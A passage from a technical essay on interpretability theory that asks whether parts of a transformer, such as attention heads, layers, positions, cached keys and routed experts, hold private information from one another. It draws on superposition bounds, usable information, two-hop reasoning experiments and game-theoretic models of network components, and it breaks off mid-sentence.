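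Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a stream needs if it stores $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active on any input. If readers may use any method of decoding, about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, by a known result from signal processing. If each reader must recover its feature with one weighted sum, the number is at least on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k},$$

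and about $k^2 \log m$ is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the requirement for unrestricted readers and roughly quadruples it for linear ones. Between the two lie streams that contain every feature but in which some linear readers will misread some inputs. Garg and colleagues show that giving the reader a threshold does not help much. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) has a name for features that some decoder can recover but no linear decoder can: they are in "non-linear superposition".

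These requirements cover the worst combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for any one fixed combination, about $k \log m$ dimensions are enough for linear reading with high probability. Networks can also correct errors as they compute. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes an earlier construction that handles on the order of $d^{3/2}$ features by adding an error-correcting layer after each layer of computation, and another that gets close to $d^2$ by applying a threshold after every stage. So interference probably gives a component a wrong reading only on occasional inputs, while a narrow read-out limits the component on every input.

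Training may also move interference away from the features that a component responds to. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested this in a small model that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions. When trained only to reconstruct the features, the model arranged them in ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then added an attention head and trained it to attend when the receiving token had one particular feature and the source token had another. Those two features moved to right angles to all the others, and the other 18 shared the remaining eight dimensions.

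The head in this experiment could have read all ten dimensions, but after training its matrix Ω had only one large singular value, so it responded almost entirely to one direction in each of its two inputs. A component can therefore learn a narrow read-out even when its design doesn't require one. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella also penalised the model directly for interference, which makes the clean separation less surprising than it would be in a language model.

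### Usable information

A component can also receive everything relevant and still fail to use it. Suppose the stream has two dimensions that carry one bit each, $a$ and $b$, without overlap, and all four combinations are equally likely. The relevant quantity is the exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. A component that reads both dimensions can distinguish all four cases, so by the partition definition it knows the exclusive-or.

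Now suppose the component is a neuron that fires when $r_1a + r_2b > t$. To get all four cases right, it must fire when only $a$ is 1 and when only $b$ is 1, so $r_1 > t$ and $r_2 > t$. It must not fire when both bits are 0, so $t \ge 0$, or when both are 1, so $r_1 + r_2 \le t$. The first three conditions imply $r_1 + r_2 > 2t \ge t$, which contradicts the last. Such a neuron can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by firing whenever at least one bit is 1.

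*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced a measure for this problem. Its motivating case is an army that intercepts encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans in the usual sense, due to the mathematician Claude Shannon, but they are of little use to anyone who cannot decrypt them. The measure therefore depends on a family $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules that a reader is able to apply. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after the reader receives $X$ is the average penalty under the best rule in the family:

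$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\, \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the rule assigns to the true value. Usable information is the amount by which the reader's uncertainty given $X$ falls below $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$, the uncertainty with no input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information equals Shannon's measure if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function.

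In the two-bit example, an unlimited reader gets one bit of information about the exclusive-or. A reader that sees the same two bits but can only turn a weighted sum of them into a probability (logistic regression) gets exactly zero. It could make confident predictions that are right in three cases out of four, but the penalty for a confident error in the fourth outweighs the gain, so its best rule is to answer 50 percent every time.

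Two neurons that replace negative inputs with zero can solve the problem together:

$$\max(0,\, a + b) - 2\max(0,\, a + b - 1) = a \oplus b.$$

An MLP layer with neurons that compute the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$ can write the result to the stream along a new direction, where any later component can read it with one weighted sum. The new signal is a function of $a$ and $b$, so total information has not increased, but usable information about the exclusive-or has gone from zero to one bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that, in general, processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. A component may therefore have an advantage over another that receives the same input, and lose that advantage as soon as it writes out its result.

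### Whether this counts as private information

Chess provides an argument against counting limited reading as private information. A grandmaster may see a forced checkmate that a beginner misses, yet game theorists call chess a game of perfect information because both players see the whole board. The beginner lacks skill. In Yüksel's notation, η describes what reaches a decider, and γ is the rule that turns it into an action. The threshold neuron receives both bits through η but is limited in which γ it can carry out. By this argument, a network of limited components has restricted strategies but no private information.

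Encryption is the best argument for this view. With public-key encryption, the coded message and the published key together determine the original text. By the partition definition, anyone who intercepts the message therefore knows the original text, and the sender has no private information. In practice, people still treat the text as secret, and cryptographers define security against adversaries with limited computing resources. Likewise, in the coin game, if Alice shows Bob an encrypted record of how the coin landed and he cannot decode it, he will guess as he would have without it, and Alice will have the same reasons to mislead him.

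Whether a limit on a network component counts as a rule of the game depends on whether training can change it. Training can turn a component's input weights towards directions that it used to ignore. It also determines which 64 dimensions a head's queries read, much as a person chooses which newspaper to buy. But the architecture sets the limit of 64 dimensions, so that limit is a rule of the game. The threshold neuron's inability to compute exclusive-or is also a rule, because no choice of weights can fix it.

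While a trained network processes text, its weights stay fixed, so all these limits have the same effect on behaviour as private information. It seems sensible to count them as private information in that setting, provided one specifies the reader and the precision. During training, only the architectural limits qualify. If a later head does not read the direction that carries a signal, the next updates may make it read that direction if this lowers the loss.

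### Low-rank channels in real models

The rank of a matrix gives only an upper limit on how many directions a component can read. Several experiments have measured how many directions attention heads actually use to pass signals to one another. Most use the singular value decomposition, which splits a head's matrix into a sum of parts that each read along one direction and write along another. In GPT-2 small, a head's matrix has 64 such parts.

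*Talking Heads* used this method on the chain of heads that handles repeated names. The composition score between whole heads was too noisy to be useful, as pairs known to interact scored no higher than random pairs. Scores for individual parts of heads were much clearer. When the parts of a layer-8 head were scored against the layer-9 head, one part scored five standard deviations above their average. The signal that steers the layer-9 head away from the repeated name used one dimension per sending head, and the signal that marks a repeated name used two. Removing the best-matching part of a single head generally weakened the steering by 7 to 14 percent, although it made little difference for one of the four heads. The paper found no comparable channel into the keys of later heads.

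The same channel can run out of capacity. The researchers gave GPT-2 small a list of items, then repeated the list in a different order with one item left out, which the model had to supply. They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. Accuracy fell as the lists grew. To find out why, they took three directions written by the steering heads, set the signal to many points in this three-dimensional space, and recorded which item the layer-9 head attended to. The space was divided into wedges, one for each position in the list. At nine or ten items, the wedges became small and started to break up.

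Setting the signal to a suitable point for the correct item raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent on three-item lists. With the same intervention, accuracy on eight-item lists reached about 51 percent, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four-item lists. The model therefore used the channel poorly even when there was room in it. This crowding keeps information from the layer-9 head without anything like concealment. The items are still in the text, and the vectors at their positions still represent them, but the head depends on a signal too coarse to identify the right one.

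Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, found that signals between heads in GPT-2 small often use only a few singular directions. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turned this into a method for explaining why a head attends from one token to another in a particular case. The method looks for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

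The difficulty is that a head's attention weights compete with each other, so one cannot simply add up contributions to a weight. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do*, gives the substitute they used, called relative attention:

$$c_{ds} = A'_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j \le d,\; j \ne s} A'_{dj}.$$

The method takes the raw score for the chosen source token minus the average score for the other available tokens. It splits this difference exactly into contributions from singular directions and then from earlier components, and keeps the smallest sets that account for the total. The subspaces were consistently small. Removing the signals changed the model's performance, even though it barely changed the direction of the stream vectors.

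Franco, Rohr and colleagues refined the method by using the true attention weights and testing each pairing of an earlier component with a singular direction separately. On sentences with a repeated name, the original method found an average of 205 components and 639 connections per prompt in GPT-2 small, while the refined method found 85 components and 154 connections. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, the number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Most of the remaining signals used a single direction.

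The content of a channel also varies with the text. In GPT-2 small, the layer-9 head receives markedly different signals depending on which name comes first. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a feature that an automatic procedure labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. The head relies on more general cues about sentence structure when the correct name comes first. Franco, Rohr and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are only suggestive. The method also does not trace what leads an MLP layer to write a given signal.

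Such results show that where a head attends depends on very little of the residual stream. They are weaker evidence that the signals are private, because many components could read the same small part of the stream. To show that a signal is private, one would also have to show that other components ignore its direction, which tracing the inputs of one head at a time does not do. Franco and Crovella also report "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads", which would be hard to explain if each signal had a single recipient.

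### How much of the stream later components use

Each head reads little of the stream, but the model as a whole may still use most of it. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, compressed stream vectors to fewer dimensions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In six models with up to 7 billion weights, the final vector needed between 71 and 88 percent of its dimensions to keep perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, within 5 percent of normal. For GPT-2 small, the figure was 83 percent, or about 640 dimensions. These are upper estimates, since a better compression method might need fewer.

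The number of coordinates needed depends on what one wants to read. About six were enough to estimate how uncertain GPT-2 small was about the next token, while the full set of probabilities needed hundreds. The directions in which the vector varies most were of little use for prediction. A push along the eight directions that most affect the output changed the predicted probabilities by 6.0 nats on average (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). A push of the same size changed them by 0.56 nats along random directions and by 0.12 nats along the eight directions of greatest variation.

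Quemy also found that different readers use different directions. He kept only 64 directions at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Perplexity rose to 264 when he kept the 64 that matter most to the final output matrix, but only to 130 when he kept the 64 with the greatest variation. Quemy explains that layers 7 to 11 amplify directions that would have little effect through the output matrix alone. This is fairly direct evidence that read-outs differ in a real model, although these readers, the output matrix and a block of five layers, are much larger units than a head.

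*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) finds a far smaller number using a different measurement. It tracks how small changes in the input vector of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B affect the last layer. Of 4,096 directions, only about seven had a substantial effect there. In another model, OLMo, the corresponding number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it, so the bottleneck is mostly learned. The Llama result is probably compatible with Quemy's. The seven directions describe how one pass through the model responds to small changes, while Quemy counted the directions needed across many texts, and different texts may depend on different ones. Whatever fades before the last layer is lost to all the components there, so it is public noise among them, but components in early layers could still have used it.

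Addition also hides which component wrote what. If the stream contains $4w$, one neuron may have written all of it or two may have written $2w$ each, and later components cannot distinguish these cases from the total. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) observes that features from early layers remain in the sum but later layers can no longer address them individually. The design it builds on removes this ambiguity by keeping the output of every earlier layer separate and letting later layers select among them.

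Other designs change the width of the channel. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports on models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With about 337 million weights, a model with one stream and learned connections had 2.5 percent lower perplexity than the standard design. A second stream gave most of the further gain, and going to three or four lowered perplexity by only about another 0.5 percent. In these models, at least, the stream does not seem severely short of space.

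A narrower channel doesn't necessarily create asymmetries either. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model that compresses its 512-dimensional stream to 128 dimensions before the heads in a layer compute their values. On average, the model used only 46 percent of that capacity. Whatever the compression discards is missing from the values of every head in the layer, so differences between the heads can arise only from what each one reads from the remaining 128 dimensions.

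## The view that order, position and routing create private information

Components that receive the same vector can still have different information if each reads only part of it, but most pairs of components in a transformer receive different vectors. They work at different depths or at different positions in the text, and in mixture-of-experts models, many experts receive nothing for a given token. These differences come from the network's wiring, so they remain even if we count everything that reaches a component as its information.

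### Depth

During one pass through the model, information can travel from layer $\ell$ at position $i$ to layer $m$ at position $j$ only if $\ell < m$ and $i \le j$. In some pairs of components, therefore, neither can send information to the other. Layer 5 at position 10 and layer 8 at position 3 are such a pair, because the first is later in the text and the second is later in the computation.

Depth by itself creates a weaker asymmetry than this suggests. Take the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which should continue with "Yoko Ono". A middle layer may write a vector that stands for John Lennon, and the layers before it never receive that vector. But "John Lennon" follows from the words "the performer of Imagine", which reach early layers too. If the vectors in those layers differ for every text, as Nikolaou and colleagues found in the layers they checked, then by the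 partition definition an early layer already has any information that a later layer will compute. The later layer has an advantage in usable information, because it can read with one weighted sum something that the early layer cannot compute.

This matters when an early layer could have used the result. A language model stores facts in its weights, and each layer has its own weights. If the weights that link John Lennon to his wife are in layer 6 and the vector for John Lennon first appears in layer 9, the model may be unable to combine the two, even though it has both.

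### Two-hop questions

Researchers call the query about "Imagine" a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts, and they call John Lennon the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 such queries and tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion weights. They left out queries that a model could answer without the name of the song or without the word "performer". To check whether a vector stood for a particular entity, they copied it into a second prompt that led the model to describe the entity in words.

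In queries that Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 8 of 40 on average, at the last token of "the performer of Imagine". The final answer first appeared at about layer 17 on average, at the last token of the query.

Biran and colleagues then turned to queries that a model got wrong even though it answered each half correctly on its own. They recorded the vector at a late layer, then ran the same query again and inserted the vector into an earlier layer at the same position. This gave the early layers a result they could not otherwise receive. The procedure, called back-patching, produced the right answer in 32 to 66 percent of the failed cases, depending on the model and the position.

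That is good evidence that the missing facts were in the model and that order was part of the problem. However, the test was lenient. A query counted as a success if any pairing of a late layer with an early one worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. The timing data are also mixed, since the bridge entity appeared later in failed queries than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

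A smaller experiment shows how the problem can arise during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. It learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, but failed when it had seen the second fact only on its own. Whether the first fact had appeared in two-hop questions made no lasting difference.

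Zhang and colleagues traced this to the upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. From layer 5 onwards, a single matrix could reproduce this step almost perfectly. Training therefore did not require the upper layers to learn how to look up a fact from a vector produced by the lower layers. When the researchers trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as vectors instead of words, accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially.

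The same explanation may apply to a result in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). Models such as GPT-4o could not combine two facts they had just learned through extra training, but they could sometimes combine a new fact with one from their original training. The older fact had probably appeared in many contexts.

### Evidence against a strict order

If each hop needs its own layers, longer chains should need deeper models. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and found that the number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the training data required grew exponentially.

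Models trained on ordinary text do not always work through the hops in order, though. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used the same copying method as Biran and colleagues on questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-hop question first appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average. The first bridge entity appeared later, at layer 5.6, at the token that names the question's subject. They found no such reversal in two-hop questions, and in another model, GPT-J, the final answer to four-hop questions still came well after the first bridge entity. They attribute the reversal to early layers recalling many loosely related facts at once, including possible answers, and later attention layers selecting among them. If so, an early layer can sometimes contribute the right answer without having the intermediate result.

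Models can also fail two-hop questions when the text supplies every fact they need, and facts stored in the wrong layer cannot explain those failures. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with up to 8 billion weights and tested them on short texts. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and most models did little better. Transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50 percent, but most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

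Larger models do much better on multi-hop questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of two-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-hop and 34 percent of three-hop questions right. The order of layers therefore makes such questions harder but not impossible, perhaps because larger models store important facts at several depths.

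### Ways back to the early layers

In an ordinary transformer, a late layer can influence an early one only through the token the model chooses, which the early layers receive at the next position. This channel is narrow. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token carries at most 15.6 bits, whereas the stream vector has 768 numbers.

Some designs add a wider channel. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes "back-attention", which lets lower layers use what higher layers produced at other positions. Back-attention substantially improved accuracy on multi-hop questions. *T^2MLR* (2026) adds a path from a middle layer at one token to an earlier middle layer at the next token.

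Looped transformers run the same blocks more than once. Raschka explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* that the model Nanbeige4.2-3B passes its vectors through 22 blocks and then through the same 22 blocks again, so the 23rd step uses the weights of block 1. If a component is a set of weights, block 1 receives the results of block 22. If each use of the weights counts as a separate decider, as in Witsenhausen's model, the network has 44 steps and no information travels backwards. Either way, facts stored in the early blocks become available for a second lookup. Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers of their small model share weights with the lower four, and the model then answered all the types of two-hop question.

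According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses looping. Researchers including OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company had limited its use of looping. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts that allowed no written reasoning. Astra managed chains of roughly four or five hops, and Sol managed two or three. Subramani suspects that looping helps by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts from early layers. The comparison cannot test this because the two models probably differ in many other ways.

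### Position

Each token has its own stream, and nothing from later in the text can reach it. In "The bank flooded" and "The bank lent", every component at the word "bank" receives the same input in every layer. Components at the third word can distinguish the two sentences, but no weights or amount of computation would let components at "bank" do so. This is the clearest case of private information in a transformer, because it holds under the strict definition and doesn't depend on what counts as usable.

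Earlier positions also start with information that later ones lack. Before the first attention layer, each stream contains only its own token, so any two positions are like Alice and Bob with a coin each. Elhage and colleagues note that a model with no layers could predict the next token only from the present one. For example, it could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it could not use the rest of the sentence. Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so earlier positions never receive the information that later ones start with.

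A user can partly make up for this by writing the question twice. Every token in the second copy comes after the whole first copy, so even the components at its first word can use the end of the question. Greenblatt found that repetition clearly improved answers to multi-hop questions. Adding meaningless text after the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, worked about as well, and raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-hop questions from 46 to 60 percent. Both methods give the model extra positions where its components can use the whole question.

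Attention is no longer the only connection between positions in every model. Allen-Zhu tested "Canon layers", which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of the vectors at that token and the three before it:

$$x_t' = x_t + \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k \odot x_{t-k}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector at token $t$, each $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, one per dimension, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights do not depend on the text, so a token always receives something from its immediate neighbours, whether or not any head attends to them. Canon layers improved transformers at every size tested. They make nearby information more public but don't pass information from later tokens to earlier ones.

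Other designs make earlier text less accessible. Linear models replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at each token, so later positions receive only a compressed summary of it. In Allen-Zhu's tests, some of these models matched transformers on standard benchmarks but could not reliably find a birth year stated within the previous 500 tokens.

### Cached keys and values

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values from earlier positions in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Each attention head uses only its own keys and values or, in many recent models, those it shares with a small group of heads. MLP layers don't read the cache. At first sight, the cache looks like private memory, because only the head or group that wrote an entry can read it.

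However, the cache entries contain no new information. A head computes its keys and values by multiplying the stream vector by fixed matrices, and every other head in the layer receives the same vector. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) proves that the cache is redundant. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, a program can store one 5 KB stream vector per token instead of 136 KB of keys and values, then recompute the keys and values exactly. So at the position where the model creates an entry, it gives the head no private information relative to the rest of the layer.

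Components at a later position, however, do not receive the earlier stream vector, only the information that heads carry over from it. Suppose the stream at "Marie" contains one number for gender and one for nationality, and that head A's values include only gender and head B's only nationality. If B does not attend to "Marie" from a later position, the nationality does not reach that position through this layer, even though both heads could read the vector containing it. Each head's access to the earlier position is therefore private until the head writes its result, which every later layer at the new position then receives.

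The cache also lasts only as long as the text it was computed from, whereas a person's memory of a text might last longer. If the user changes an early word, the model has to recompute the keys and values from that point on. The cache is better thought of as a set of separate channels than as private storage for heads.

### How much attention needs to pass on

Counting separate channels does not measure how much information they carry. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) measured this information in vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares called patches and give each patch its own stream. Unlike language models, they let every patch attend to every other. Each stream begins with information about a different part of the image, and streams can share that information only through attention.

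Murphy used a small model with 12 blocks of three heads each and put a bottleneck on what each of the 36 heads writes. The bottleneck turns the head's output into a noisy code and then back into a vector. The more a code differs from pure noise, the more information it can carry. Murphy added this cost to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{\text{heads, patches}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \Delta)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big).$$

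The first term penalises wrong classifications. In the second, Δ is what the head would have written, $q(z \mid \Delta)$ is the distribution of its code $z$, and $\mathcal N(0, I)$ is the noise. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is an upper limit on the information sent, in nats. A larger β increases the penalty on communication.

Without attention, the model still classified 69.2 percent of images correctly, compared with 78.2 percent for the unmodified model. Allowing about one nat of communication for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, and allowing one nat per patch added about two more. Patches that could not communicate disagreed widely, often spreading their votes over the equivalent of more than 50 of the 100 classes. They agreed more as communication became less restricted.

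When the penalty on sending information was highest, only one of the 36 heads sent anything. Its signal to a patch indicated roughly whether similar patches appeared elsewhere in the image. Murphy checked this by pasting 4, 16 or 64 copies of a patch into an image, and the signal grew with the number of copies. Three models trained from different starting weights all developed such a head. A patch's own contents don't show whether it is part of a repeated pattern, so the information still sent under the highest penalty was information that no patch contained by itself.

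The experiment suggests that most of the differences between streams can remain without harming the result much. This is partly due to the task, since a single patch of fur may be enough to identify an animal. But the next word in a text often depends on one particular earlier word, so a language model without attention would do far worse.

### Erased signals

In the simplest picture of the residual stream, each layer receives everything that earlier layers received and more. Control theorists would call this a classical information structure. This no longer holds if a layer erases information from the stream, because earlier layers then have usable information that later layers at the same position lack.

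In a four-layer language model called gelu-4l, for example, one head in the first layer writes a signal that remains in the stream throughout the second layer. Six heads in the third layer then write roughly the opposite, removing about 90 percent of it. These heads respond to the signal itself, since most of the removal stopped when experimenters subtracted the signal from the inputs to the third-layer heads' values. Components in the second layer and heads in the third can therefore use the signal, but the third layer's MLP and the fourth layer receive little of it.

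Erasure also changes the stream at only one position and only from one depth onwards. Before it happens, a second-layer head at a later token may have copied the signal into another stream, where it remains unless something removes it there too. The KV cache also keeps second-layer keys and values that reflect the signal, so second-layer heads at much later tokens can read it after the third layer has removed it from the original position.

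A signal can be removed without any motive for hiding it. Removing a used signal frees space in a crowded stream, and other components may already have turned the signal into a more useful form. Unless later layers can reconstruct the signal from what remains, the effect on them is the same as if it had never been there.

### Experts and the router

Routing can withhold the entire vector from a component. Suppose a layer has eight experts and its router selects two for each token. At the word "bank", the router multiplies the stream vector $x$ by a matrix with eight rows, which gives one score per expert. Expert 1 scores 2, expert 3 scores 1 and the others score less. The model runs only experts 1 and 3. One common rule for their weights gives expert 1

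$$g_1 = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73,$$

and expert 3 the remaining 0.27. The layer then adds $0.73\,E_1(x) + 0.27\,E_3(x)$ to the stream.

Experts 1 and 3 both receive the whole of $x$, so at this word neither has private information relative to the other unless only their read-outs count as information. The other six receive nothing. For expert 5, all the texts that could lead up to this position without the router selecting it belong to one large cell. The texts for which the router does select it fall into cells as fine as those of any other MLP. If the model uses its experts evenly, which designers often encourage with an extra term in the loss, each expert runs on a quarter of the tokens and its large cell covers the other three quarters.

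The router receives the whole vector $x$ for every token, but it chooses which experts receive $x$ using only eight scores computed from it. These scores can respond to at most eight directions, so in a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream, a subspace of at least 4,088 dimensions has no effect on the choice.

Most of the asymmetry disappears after the experts add their outputs to $x$. Later layers, including the experts in the next such layer, receive $x$ plus the combined output, which does not show what each expert contributed. A later layer can still compute which experts ran if $x$ remains readable, because the router's choice depends only on $x$.

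The model never computes the output that expert 5 would have produced, so that output isn't any component's private information. Expert 5 may store a fact in its weights that no other expert stores. That would make it a specialist, but the weights are the same for every text, so the stored fact does not distinguish one input from another and isn't private information under the partition definition. The practical effect resembles a failure on a two-hop question, because the fact is in the model but the vector that could have retrieved it never reaches the place where it is stored.

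Routers can also decide how much computation a token receives. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a design Raschka describes, a router determines how many times each token goes through a looped set of blocks. In one version, the router decides this once for each token. In another, it selects which tokens continue at each pass. If tokens from the whole text compete for places, an early token's selection can depend on later words, an influence that the rules of attention are supposed to prevent.

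### Designs that change the residual connection

The case for publicity depends on the fact that a layer adds its output to a single stream, from which all later layers read. Several recent models have replaced this arrangement. Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams at each position. With $n$ streams of $d$ numbers each, stored as the rows of a matrix $X$, a layer $F$ updates them by

$$X' = H^{\mathrm{res}} X + (H^{\mathrm{post}})^\top F(H^{\mathrm{pre}} X).$$

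*Depth Memory* (2026) explains the three mappings. $H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ combines the streams into one vector for the layer to read, $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes the streams with one another. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a four-stream version whose mappings vary from token to token.

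Each layer therefore receives a smaller share of the stored information. With four streams, the model holds $4d$ numbers at each position, but a layer receives only $d$. For any given reading weights, at least three quarters of the possible independent changes to the streams have no effect on the layer's input. An MLP layer can read the whole of an ordinary stream, but with four streams it may miss a signal completely. If $H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ is (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, the layer receives nothing from the second, third and fourth streams.

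Whether the signal later reaches that layer depends on the mixing. In the version that Motif 3 builds on, the entries of $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ are non-negative and every row and column adds up to one. Mixing therefore leaves the sum of the streams unchanged but can shrink the differences between them, so a signal stored in a difference can fade even if no component erases it. If two streams each keep 90 percent of their own content and receive 10 percent of the other's, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth at each layer, and only about 11 percent of it is left after ten layers.

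*cmHC* (2026) discusses earlier work which found that trained mixing matrices often stay close to the identity matrix. In that case, the streams exchange little, and a signal may remain in the stream where a layer first put it. The paper proposes a constraint that forces more mixing, but also argues that too much mixing makes the streams hard to tell apart. With strong mixing, some information is lost to every component, and the rest becomes more public.

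The design that *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* builds on, called attention residuals, lets each layer choose among the separate outputs of earlier layers. In the notation of *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the input to layer $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_{i<t} \alpha_{t,i}\, o_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\big(q_t^\top\, \mathrm{RMSNorm}(o_i)\big),$$

where $o_i$ is an earlier output, $q_t$ is a learned query for layer $t$, and RMSNorm rescales each output so that large ones don't win merely because of their size. In an ordinary transformer, every earlier output would count equally. Here layer 20 can give nearly all its weight to the output of layer 3 while layer 21 almost ignores it. The writer still cannot choose its readers, but the readers can now choose among writers.

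Attention residuals also make some information more public. In an ordinary residual stream, a layer that writes $-4w$ cancels an earlier $4w$ for every layer after it. Attention residuals keep each layer's output separate, so a later layer can still read the original $4w$ by giving little weight to the $-4w$.

Keeping every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so large models may use a compromise. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that sums outputs within groups of eight layers, counting attention and expert layers separately, and selects only between groups. Once a group is complete, later layers can no longer separate the outputs within it or recover what cancelled out in the sum.

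It is still unclear how much trained models keep signals apart in this way. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most methods for studying the inside of a model assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to several. Training can also deliberately make the streams differ. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) gave different streams different training objectives, whereas earlier models used one objective for all streams. Components in such a model could differ in what training rewards them for, as well as in what they receive.

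## The view that components can be modelled as players

An incentive to mislead requires different information, alternative actions, and diverging payoffs. Several researchers have supplied the last two by modelling components as players. Such a model has to specify what each player chooses, what it gains, and what it observes before choosing. Models of neural networks usually describe the choices and gains in detail but leave out the observations, whereas economic models of the brain start by assuming that its systems observe different things.

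### Training as a game

Balduzzi (2016), in *Grammars for Games*, traces the idea of components as players back to Pandemonium, a 1958 design made up of shrieking "demons". In Balduzzi's framework, each player chooses some numbers, such as the weights of one layer, and has a loss that depends on every player's choices. A "query graph" carries these choices through the computation that produces a prediction, and a "response graph" carries gradients back to the players. A player's next move may depend only on its own earlier moves and on what the response graph delivers.

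This does limit the players' information during training, since a layer receives the gradient for its own weights but not for any other layer's. But it doesn't limit what a layer can compute about a text. In Balduzzi's description of ordinary training, all layers also have the same loss, so they form a team.

Schuurmans and Zinkevich, in *Deep Learning Games* (2016), made the link between training and equilibrium exact. In their game, a "protagonist" at each neuron chooses the neuron's incoming weights and is rewarded for a low loss. An "antagonist" is rewarded for a high loss but can only replace the loss curve with a straight line that never rises above it. Other players, called "zannis", do the same for the neurons' activation functions.

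Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and its loss is θ². If the protagonist chooses θ = 1, the antagonist's best line is 2θ − 1, which touches the curve at that point. Against this line the protagonist would do better with a smaller θ, so the two choices are not an equilibrium. At θ = 0 the best line is flat, and neither player can gain by switching. The equilibrium is therefore the point where the gradient is zero. Schuurmans and Zinkevich proved that this holds for whole networks with smooth, convex activation functions and no constraints on the weights.

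In a network with one layer, every equilibrium is a best possible solution, but in deeper networks it may not be. Suppose two neurons in a chain multiply an input of 1 by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and the loss is $(1 - w_1w_2)^2$. If both weights are zero, neither player can change the output alone, so the loss stays at 1 even though $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ would reduce it to 0. The players share the same loss and neither has private information, but they still fail to coordinate. Training is unlikely to stop at such a point, but the example shows that a bad equilibrium is not evidence of private information.

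Schuurmans and Zinkevich also describe an equivalent version of their game that does contain private information. Nature picks a training example and reveals it to the antagonist and the zannis, but not to the protagonists. But the informed players only represent the loss and the activation functions. The protagonists, who choose the weights, all know equally little about the example, so their choices cannot depend on it, just as a real network's weights do not change from one text to the next.

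### Attention heads as players

Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, apply game theory directly to transformers. Their players are the attention heads. Head $i$ chooses its weights $\theta_i$ and pays a private cost

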